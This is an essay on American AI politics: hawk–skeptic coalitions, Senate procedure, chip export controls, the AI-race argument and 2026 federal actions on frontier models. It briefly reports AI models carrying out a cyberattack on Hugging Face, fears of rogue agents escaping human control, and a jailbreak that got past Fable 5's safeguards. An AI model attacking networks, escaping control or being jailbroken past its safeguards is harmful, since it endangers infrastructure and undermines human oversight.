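# Coalitions between national security hawks and AI skeptics in American politics

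## The two camps, and how American AI law gets made

In American politics, national security hawks want artificial intelligence to strengthen the United States against its rivals, while AI skeptics distrust the technology and the companies that build it. The two groups usually admit that their goals differ, but they have taken the same side in several fights in Congress, most visibly over the sale of advanced computer chips to China. Neither has the votes to pass much alone. How far they can go together in writing AI rules depends partly on what each wants and partly on congressional procedure, which makes it far easier to block a bill than to pass one.

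A national security hawk judges AI policy first by its effect on American power, above all against China. Hawks agree that the United States should stay ahead but disagree about how. Some want it to build as fast as it can, some want to keep its best hardware away from Chinese firms, and many want both.

AI skeptics expect fast AI development to harm workers, children, communities or humanity as a whole, and want government to restrain it. They mostly fear that AI works, whereas someone skeptical of a technology usually doubts that it does. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told The Dispatch in *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation* that if the enthusiasts are right, the economy faces a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and he wondered whether America would have any accountants, lawyers or truck drivers left. There are AI skeptics on both the left and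 the right.

Boosters, on the other side, want companies to build AI and everyone else to adopt it, quickly and under few rules. Their reasons may be economic or military, so a person can be both a booster and a hawk. Most elected Republicans don't hold any of these positions strongly. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* places the overwhelming majority of them in a loose middle group that is friendly to business, wary of regulation, and usually sides with the boosters, while making minor concessions when voters complain.

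### Why one line fails

These people differ on whether AI should move fast or be restrained at home, and on whether to sell technology to China or deny it. A single scale from pro-AI to anti-AI describes them tolerably except on chips. David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar", is at the pro-AI end, as are many scholars at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and the Hudson Institute, two conservative research organizations in Washington. Hawley is at the other end. Yet on selling AI chips to China, the think tanks side with Hawley against Sacks.

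Sacks wants the United States to develop AI quickly and sell its chips abroad. In Moriarty's *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026), he puts the American lead at six to nine months and warns that overregulation could erase it. The American Conservative lists him and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, among the committed optimists who would let American chipmakers sell advanced chips to Chinese customers. Huang made the strategic case for this position to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said the country is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology, provided that America gets the most advanced chips first and more of them than anyone else. Huang also has a commercial interest in those sales. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who questioned him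 that day, said afterward that Huang still "wants to sell more", according to PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026).

The AI-friendly China hawks want the United States to develop AI quickly and keep the technology from China. Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of AEI argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026) that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

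Hawley wants to restrain AI development at home and deny the technology to China. At a hearing on September 30, he called for new AI regulations and previewed a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes this stance as at odds with much of his party and the White House. In January 2025, he had gone further than most China hawks by introducing a bill to ban both exports of AI technology to China and imports from it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat, shares both goals and explicitly treats them as separate questions. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records her promising to fight for limits on AI development, then adding that, whatever people thought of regulation, she had met no American of either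 party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI.

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, is harder to place. He clearly favors restraint. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the building of AI data centers until national safeguards are in place. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country, rival or not, that lacks safeguards for safety, workers and the environment, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office. China lacks such safeguards today, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a news report on his office's website, so in practice Sanders would deny it chips.

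But Sanders's ban would lift if China passed the safeguards, while Hawley's would stay. Sanders would also cut off a close American ally that never passed them, which no hawk would accept. He has also urged Trump to negotiate an AI treaty with Beijing modeled on the Reagan–Gorbachev arms agreement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). He belongs in the cell with Hawley and Warren, but his ban comes with conditions that neither of them has set.

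| | Sell to China | Deny China technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed at home** | David Sacks, Jensen Huang | AI-friendly hawks at AEI and the Hudson Institute |
| **Restraint at home** | Almost nobody in Congress | Josh Hawley, Elizabeth Warren; Bernie Sanders, conditionally |

The bottom left cell is a coherent position, since someone could distrust both AI and the contest with China. Almost nobody in Congress holds it, because almost nobody there defends chip sales. Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, complains that "pretty much every US lawmaker" opposes them, from conservative hawks to progressives.

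The grid is crude in other ways. "Sell" covers a range of positions, since even Huang would have America get the best chips first. The grid also leaves out some disputes, such as whether the government should own shares in AI companies. The American Conservative found disagreement on that question among both skeptics and boosters.

### Two bills, two majorities

A cross-cutting coalition is an alliance on one issue between members of camps that oppose each other on most others. The grid shows how one forms. In a hypothetical Senate where members vote only by conviction, 15 want speed and sales, 30 want speed and denial, 50 want restraint and denial, and 5 want restraint and sales.

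The first bill would ban chip exports. All 80 senators in the "deny" column vote for it. The second would require government testing of frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. All 55 senators in the "restraint" row vote for it. Both bills have majorities. Fifty senators vote for both, 30 hawks vote only for the chip bill, and 5 skeptics vote only for the testing bill.

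Real bills of both kinds are before Congress. Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict chip sales to China, and a bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would set up a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. The chip bill has been moving, but the testing bill has not. One reason may be that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and in the imaginary Senate the testing bill is five short. Its sponsors could look for those five among the 30 hawks who want speed at home, but they would have to present testing as a matter of security. Hawley and Blumenthal seem to be doing this already. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes the letter in which they press for a vote by pointing to rogue AI agents that could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure", a concern a hawk can share without having any view on chatbots or jobs.

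### What it takes to pass a law, and to stop one

The 60-vote requirement comes from the filibuster, the Senate practice that lets a minority keep debate open on most bills until 60 of the 100 senators vote to close it. Nominations and certain budget bills are exempt. After both chambers pass the same text, the president can veto it. Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which at full attendance means 67 senators and 290 representatives.

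Donald Trump is president until January 2029, and Republicans control both chambers until the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then hold at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026).

Even a united Democratic Party would need about six Republican senators to get an ordinary AI bill to Trump's desk. Overriding his veto would take roughly thirteen Republican senators and about 35 House Republicans. Trump has shown little interest in such bills, and in September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, as Solender reported. Any bill that has not passed by January 3 expires with the old Congress, and its sponsors have to start again in the new one.

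The same arithmetic makes bills easy to block. Forty-one senators can hold up most bills, and so can a House majority or, often, one committee chair who declines to schedule a vote. Members of a blocking coalition only have to agree on stopping a proposal, and each can have a different reason. Such a coalition formed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. To pass a law, a coalition needs enough votes and agreement on the text, including who enforces the rule, against whom and with what penalty.

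Many AI alliances have not reached that point. In June 2026 Warren and Hawley jointly demanded that data centers disclose their energy use, and Penta Group's *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* (2026) counts their alliance among the "coalitions of convenience" that could break up when the debate moves from disclosure to enforcement. Penta is a consultancy with clients to advise, but the warning is sound, because calling for disclosure commits neither senator to much.

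The annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy, offers a way around much of this. Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Few members want to vote against the military, so legislators try to attach other measures to the bill. Banks got his chip bill into the Senate's version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

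After a measure gets into one chamber's version of the defense bill, leaders of both chambers negotiate a final text, and the committees that normally handle the subject expect a say. The Senate Banking Committee handles export controls, the rules that forbid the sale of listed goods to listed countries or require a license for it. Its chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, had therefore become the last lawmaker whose consent the chip measures needed. He signaled support for the first time on December 3, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A president can also veto a defense bill, but Congress may override the veto, as it did within ten days when Trump vetoed one in December 2020.

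A provision attached to a larger bill in this way is called a rider. Spending bills carry riders too, but those lapse unless Congress renews them each year. Using the defense bill has a drawback that skeptics tend to underrate. The people who handle it work on defense, and they naturally prefer measures they can justify on defense grounds. When national security agencies take over an issue and apply their own reasoning to it, scholars of international relations call the process securitization. A chip ban gets through this process intact, but protection for truck drivers would probably be weakened or dropped.

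### Orders, statutes and the states

A president who cannot get a law, or does not want one, can sign an executive order. Orders are quick to issue, but the next president can revoke them. Joe Biden signed his main AI order in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, calling it a source of "barriers to American AI innovation". Company promises are even weaker than orders. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI executives signed in September 2026, relies on corporate commitments and creates no regulator (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

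Congress has given the Commerce Department lasting authority to impose export controls, but each administration decides which chips need a license and who gets one. The government currently allows Nvidia's H200 chips into China case by case, while Banks's bill targets the newer Blackwell generation. Hawks who distrust the president's judgment on China therefore want the ban in a statute, so that the president cannot trade it away. How long a statutory ban lasts still depends on its text. Faisal says the proposed Blackwell ban would last at least 18 months, which is short for a law. A measure counts as durable if it is still in law, and still enforced, after control of the White House or Congress changes hands.

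States also make AI law, and Congress can stop them. Preemption occurs when a federal law, or a federal order with legal authority behind it, overrides state laws on the same subject. Its two main forms are a floor, which sets a federal minimum and lets states demand more, and a ceiling, which forbids states to go further. Boosters want a ceiling so that companies face one set of rules instead of fifty, while skeptics want a floor or no preemption at all.

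This gives the two sides something to trade. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that paired a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. Two days after that report, organizations ranging from Public Citizen, on the left, to the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They wanted the federal power but opposed overriding state laws, insisting that states keep the right to add their own rules.

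### Why unlike people vote together

The economist Bruce Yandle gave alliances of this sort their most famous name in "Bootleggers and Baptists", a 1983 article in the magazine *Regulation*. His example was laws in the American South that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors one day a week. The two groups did not need to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could repeat in public, and the bootleggers had a financial interest in keeping the laws in place. Yandle also pointed out that the laws restricted legal sales but not drinking itself, which suited the bootleggers.

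Hawks and skeptics do not fit the pattern neatly, since neither group stands to make money from a chip ban or a testing rule. Both look more like the theory's Baptists, who support a rule on principle, though their principles differ. The theory is still useful as a reminder to ask who profits from the details. American AI developers gain if their Chinese competitors cannot buy chips, whatever the senators' motives. Large companies may also prefer light rules that they helped to write. Franzen cites reporting by Semafor that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, circulated language that ended up in the September accord.

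Yandle explains how odd alliances form, while an older idea in political science concerns how such alliances affect the politics around them. In 1920 the sociologist Edward Ross argued that a society with many conflicts running in different directions is safer than one split along a single line, because it is "sewn together by its inner conflicts". Seymour Martin Lipset's *Political Man* (1960) made this idea central to the study of democracy. If Hawley needs the hawks next month on chips, he has a reason not to treat them as enemies this month on testing, which he would lack if every dispute pitted the same people against each other.

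Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor proposed a way to measure this in *The Analysis of Political Cleavages* (1970). Their measure is the share of all possible pairs of people who are on the same side of one division and on opposite sides of the other. The imaginary Senate above has 4,950 pairs of senators, of whom 2,275 agree on exactly one of the two questions, so the measure is about 46 percent. It would be zero if all the restrainers favored denial and all the speed-seekers favored sales, because each pair would then agree on both questions or on neither.

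The theory has a weakness. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues followed voters in an Ohio county through the 1940 presidential campaign and found that people under pressure from both sides tended to lose interest and decide late. Overlapping divisions may lead legislators to compromise, but they may also make them prefer not to vote at all, as much of the large Republican middle seems to. The divisions also soften conflict only if members of Congress care about chips and testing for their own sake. If AI becomes a matter of party loyalty, senators will vote with their party rather than according to their views on those issues.

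## The security case for building AI fast

The most influential argument against AI regulation in Washington is about security. Its proponents say that the country that leads in AI will be the strongest, that China is close behind, and that the United States therefore must not adopt rules that slow its companies. Trump said in Ireland on September 13, "Whoever wins AI wins." In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) sums up Trump's doctrine as building faster, regulating less and beating China.

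Sacks makes the argument most consistently. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, made it in 2025 when he announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and warned against "European-style regulations". The American Conservative still counts him among the Republicans who try to balance competing interests. House Speaker Mike Johnson's position is closer to delaying regulation than opposing it. He rejected an emergency moratorium in September, but said he would recall the House to vote on AI rules "if we had the solution". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in a January 2026 strategy memo that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its makers intend.

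### The argument step by step

1. AI will decide military and economic power.
2. China is close enough to overtake the United States.
3. Rules slow the leader more than the follower.
4. Rules at home therefore endanger the country.

The claim about power has a precedent in the work of the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued that a large imbalance of power keeps the peace because the stronger side doesn't need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to try. A lead of a few months in AI could also grow by itself if AI systems take over AI research.

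The claim about rules rests on the idea that the leader has to discover things the follower can copy, while American laws do not bind China. Sacks made this point in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled American ones. He wrote that Biden had hamstrung American companies with his AI order without asking whether China would do the same.

People can accept this case and still think AI is dangerous. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, warned Congress in 2023 of grave threats from AI but argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. He has since changed his emphasis. In September 2026 he called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that competitive pressure should not "justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

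*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025), by a law professor at Peking University, is the fullest reply. It calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and defines it as the belief that each month of extra speed is worth more to security than any reduction in risk. Most advocates don't need a claim that strong, because they only have to show that the particular rules being proposed would reduce security overall.

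### What a short lead is worth

China is close behind the United States in AI. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular public ranking fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Those figures are old, but Sacks's own estimate of the American lead is also small, at six to nine months. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

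Abiri draws the opposite conclusion from this closeness. Companies publish their models and researchers change jobs. The price of running a model of a given ability also fell 280-fold in about two years. If rivals catch up within months whatever America spends, dropping safeguards to move faster would give the country a lead of only a few months.

The disagreement is about what a country could do in those months. An eight-month lead in chatbots brings some sales, but the same lead in breaking into foreign computer networks or automating AI research might matter a great deal. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice could be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

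Being first also matters less if power comes from using AI widely. China has prioritized cheap, practical applications over top benchmark scores, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). A country could build the best model first and still fall behind in manufacturing or logistics.

### Whether rules slow America more

Trump was wrong when he told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November that China had no such restrictions on AI. China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023. Providers must file their algorithms with the government, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Baidu held back its ERNIE chatbot for about six months while regulators finished their assessment, according to Abiri, though most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks.

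The Chinese government also worries about the race, and its final AI rules dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft. Much of what remains is censorship, which does little to prevent catastrophic accidents. Still, the Chinese companies that American companies compete against are regulated.

Abiri goes further and argues that good rules don't have to slow anyone down, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies test new products under supervision, and participants raised 15 percent more money. But the regulator chose those companies, and results for payment apps may not apply to frontier models. The median review time for new American drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, which shows that a well-funded regulator is faster than a poorly funded one, but not that either is faster than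 no regulator. Abiri also admits that the Dodd-Frank banking law added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

The race argument is much stronger against limits on training than against tests before release, because limits on training slow progress itself, while tests delay each release by a fixed time. Suppose the American lead is eight months. If every American company must wait two months for testing before each release but can continue its research, the lead in released models falls to six months and stays there. If a law instead makes American progress 10 percent slower, the lead shrinks by 1.2 months a year and disappears in just under seven years. Both losses are smaller if Chinese companies advance partly by copying American ones, since slowing American companies then slows Chinese ones too.

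### Whether speed makes the country safer

Even if rules do slow AI development, they may prevent something worse than delay. Abiri tests this over three periods taken from Amodei's July 2023 Senate testimony.

| Period | Main threat | How removing rules makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| About one year | Disinformation and cyberattacks | Nobody has to label fake media, disclose how platforms promote it, or pay for the harm |
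| One to three years | Biological weapons | Developers can skip testing and screening, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public |
| Over three years | AI that escapes human control | Rivals cut safety work, steal each other's models and have reasons to strike first |

The last period, counted from Amodei's testimony, began in July 2026. That month, OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company, according to ABC News. Amodei said he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet. The race argument barely applies to this kind of damage, because the danger came from an American company's product and a larger lead over China would not have prevented it.

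Abiri's point about diffusion makes the biological threat harder to address. If abilities spread within months, American safeguards keep a dangerous model from terrorists only until a foreign company releases an equivalent. Abiri proposes international coordination, so this reply to the race argument also depends partly on China.

Sacks and his allies suspect that the leading companies want rules that would lock in their position. He says executives who want to slow down should do so themselves, and Johnson also says the labs do not need Congress for this. But a company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, just as Sacks thinks a country that slows down alone loses to China. His argument against unilateral restraint by countries therefore seems to apply to companies too.

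### Selling chips to the rival

This camp is divided over selling chips to China. Supporters of sales argue that developers write software for particular hardware and find it expensive to switch, so a Chinese industry built on Nvidia chips will keep needing them, while a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a captive market. According to Phenomenal World, Huang used the dependence argument in 2025 to persuade Trump to allow sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's export rules.

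Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then explained the strategy on television. America would sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials were furious and told developers not to buy the H20. A few weeks later, China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

This is a serious problem for the theory. Making a customer dependent works best when the customer doesn't notice, and Beijing had already seen Washington cut off supplies. A black market worth about $1 billion suggests that Chinese companies were keener to buy the chips than their government was, so the strategy might still work if Beijing lets them buy. Hawks who prefer export controls reply that China cannot make enough good chips, so every chip sold adds to its computing power.

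The administration has not settled the question either. It was still licensing some sales when it moved in November to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

This camp objects most strongly to limits on how the armed forces use AI. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract for its Claude models, barred the military from using them for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. But in a January memorandum, Hegseth called for contracts that allowed any lawful use.

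Anthropic refused to drop its conditions. In late February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that a foreign adversary might subvert. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California suspended the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to pause a parallel designation.

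The Pentagon reasonably argued that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. Many people who distrust AI companies would agree. Anthropic thought that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance and that current models were too unreliable to fire weapons on their own.

The punishment conflicts with the case for speed because it pushed one of the leading American models out of the military. The government also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and in September Trump boasted of having stopped the company "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. His administration is willing to use power over AI companies but resists rules that would bind its own use of AI. A safety law will probably have to exempt the military to win votes from this camp.

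### Trump from September to November

Trump's public position has changed several times since September. On September 13, he warned against slowing AI down but was not against some guardrails (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, said that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI, and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) suggests that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own and the safety warnings as an attempt to take it from him.

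Two weeks later, Trump announced the accord with AI executives, which includes internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In an interview broadcast on November 8, days after the midterm elections, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them, but said regulation must not leave America in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

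On November 19, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and then rejected regulation. Business Standard reported that he warned against "robust regulations", while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation". The second wording sounds like an objection to international bodies, which would leave room for an American law. But in that version he also opposed "anything to control and stifle SI" (his administration's term for AI), which could cover almost any law.

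He has changed his position less than the headlines suggest. He has opposed a slowdown throughout, and has changed his mind mainly about whether any safeguard is compatible with building AI fast. He would probably still veto a bill that looks like it would slow development, but he might sign one that requires testing models without delaying them much.

### The talks with Xi

Trump has meanwhile been discussing limits on AI with China, whose competition supposedly makes such limits impossible. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should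 keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

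Simple game theory shows why even vague talks matter. Suppose each country scores the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Racing while the rival holds back scores 4, both holding back scores 3, both racing scores 2, and holding back alone scores 1. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, which is the basic argument for racing. But if Abiri is right that an unregulated sprint also endangers the winner, the 4 should be lower, say 2.5. Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, but holding back is now the better reply to a rival that holds back, so each country would choose restraint if it trusted the other to do the same.

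The talks have not created that trust. Neither government has published a way to check the other's promises, and Washington is resisting institutions that might help. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said in September that the White House would press G20 countries not to create new AI oversight bodies. Someone who believes in the race can fairly say that an unwritten promise from Xi is no reason to slow down.

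The talks weaken the claim that China will never accept limits on AI, because Trump can hardly make that claim while seeking joint limits. They also make some domestic regulation more useful. If Trump promises Xi that American companies will keep their systems under human control, he needs a way to make them do it, and the September accord doesn't provide one because it is voluntary.

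## The security case for controls

Other hawks want more government control over AI because of the same rivalry with China. They expect the technology to decide wars, so they want to keep China from getting it and to know what American companies are about to release. Skeptics can work with these hawks more easily than with Sacks, because both groups think a company should not be the only judge of whether its model is safe.

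Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the fullest argument for this position in *The Coming AI Backlash*. He wants to deny China AI chips, the equipment for making them, computing power rented through the cloud, and American AI models. He argues that this would widen the American lead enough for the United States to test models before release, limit government surveillance, and support people who lose their jobs, without letting China overtake it.

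McGuire also warns against waiting to regulate AI. He cites two studies that found AI capabilities doubling about every four months, and calculates that the best models at the 2028 election will be 250 times as capable as those available when he wrote. Voters already dislike AI, and he expects them to dislike it more as it takes their jobs. If Congress puts off serious rules until a crisis, he thinks it will write hasty ones that fail to protect Americans and wreck the country's competitiveness. By this argument, hawks who want to keep America's lead in AI should favor moderate regulation now.

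### Has denial widened the lead?

The figures for chip production support McGuire. David Feith, a former State Department official, told the Senate Banking Committee that he estimated American production in 2026 would be equivalent to about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, against 62,000 to 160,000 for the Chinese company Huawei (Feith 2026). That would make American output 43 to 111 times as large. Chinese engineers also complain about the chip shortage. In January, Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, according to House testimony that FDD (2026), a hawkish research group, published.

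So far, though, those chips have given the United States only a short lead. Washington first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, a figure Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited to Congress. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that a Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. The lag might have been shorter without controls, but these estimates don't show it growing.

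Supporters blame the gaps in the controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China was still the largest market for chipmaking equipment, legally bought large numbers of advanced AI chips, and got around the chip rules by using foreign cloud services. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from tighter controls, argued in 2026 that they could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. That estimate may still be right, but it is untested because no administration has closed all the gaps.

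### Who would spend the lead on safety?

The weakest step in McGuire's argument is the assumption that Americans would use a longer lead to make AI safer. In February 2025, Amodei suggested to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. He added that this plan might be futile.

A country with a two-year lead can also choose to keep all of it. A bigger lead over China does not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from racing each other. Tech companies have spent years using the China race to argue for lighter regulation, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and they could make the same argument whether the lead is eight months or two years.

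In May 2026, Trump cited the American lead in AI as a reason not to regulate when he postponed an executive order that would have asked companies to share advanced models with the government before release. He told reporters that the United States was leading everybody and that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to an article that Sen. Banks's office (2026) republished.

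McGuire would reply that the motive will come from voters. A lead over China doesn't make politicians want safety rules, but it removes their best excuse for refusing them, and he thinks that by 2028 they will need something to offer people who are angry about AI. Trump postponed one order and signed a similar one less than two weeks later, which gives this reply some support. But the American lead had not grown in that time, and officials' worry about what new models could do to computer networks seems to have mattered more.

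The reply is also stronger for measures that take little money and time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a company might spend $25 million on testing a model, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion or more it costs to train. According to the post, people at AI labs said complexity and staffing would be a bigger burden than the direct cost. Even so, a 30-day review would use up about a month of today's lead, whereas Amodei's six months would use up most of it. Governments can therefore require testing within the current lead, and need McGuire's wider one mainly for long pauses.

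His social policies hardly depend on the lead, because income support and retraining for displaced workers don't slow down AI companies. The obstacle to these policies is a shortage of votes in Congress.

### Executive Order 14409

Security officials began to act before Congress did. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar agreements with the department.

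On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it deals with ordinary cyber defense, such as a clearinghouse in which the Treasury, security agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. For new models, agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. These partners might be hospitals or banks that need to repair their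 systems before attackers get the same tool.

The order makes participation voluntary for developers and denies officials any authority to create a licensing requirement. Companies can therefore decline to take part, a gap the Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Service also describes a shift away from AI safety, including whether a model shares human values, toward protection against threats such as cyberattacks. Because the tests measure only hacking ability, the NSA could leave out a model that was mediocre at hacking but dangerously good at biology. The order does not address jobs or children.

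Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to "accelerate AI adoption", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The NSA therefore has to judge the dangers of models that the security agencies have been ordered to use.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, the Commerce Department showed how much power it had without any new law. It used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, which the company had just launched, and from the related Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). Export law allows this because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic shut down both models for everyone to make sure it complied.

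The letter did not detail the government's concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

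Anthropic had a large product to defend, but it still said the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as the process was transparent and set out in law.

Four House members, two from each party, were also troubled. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick for the evidence and legal basis for his department's action. They understood that the department had used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company, under a rule about military intelligence. They asked whether it had skipped the public process that the law requires for emerging technologies, whether rival models had the same abilities, and who would decide when Fable 5 could return.

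The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic promised to look for security risks and cooperate with the government, DW reported. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risks of the technology reaching people who are not supposed to have it.

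On June 26, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Officials approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organization, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the program is voluntary in name only. No law required OpenAI to wait, but its managers had just seen what could happen to a company that released a model the government disliked. The organization accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to a president holding such power alone and in secret.

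### A secret rulebook and a task force

In early August, the White House presented the voluntary framework required by the order to leading AI companies and declined to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported some of its contents, citing people familiar with it. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though a source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The government reviews these models in high-security facilities and may restrict the developer's own employees from using them during the review. That restriction would address a real problem, because companies often use powerful models internally long before they sell them.

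The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. China's best models are open-weight, so a hawk worried about Chinese AI should find the omission strange, though a Chinese developer would be unlikely to volunteer for a review by the NSA.

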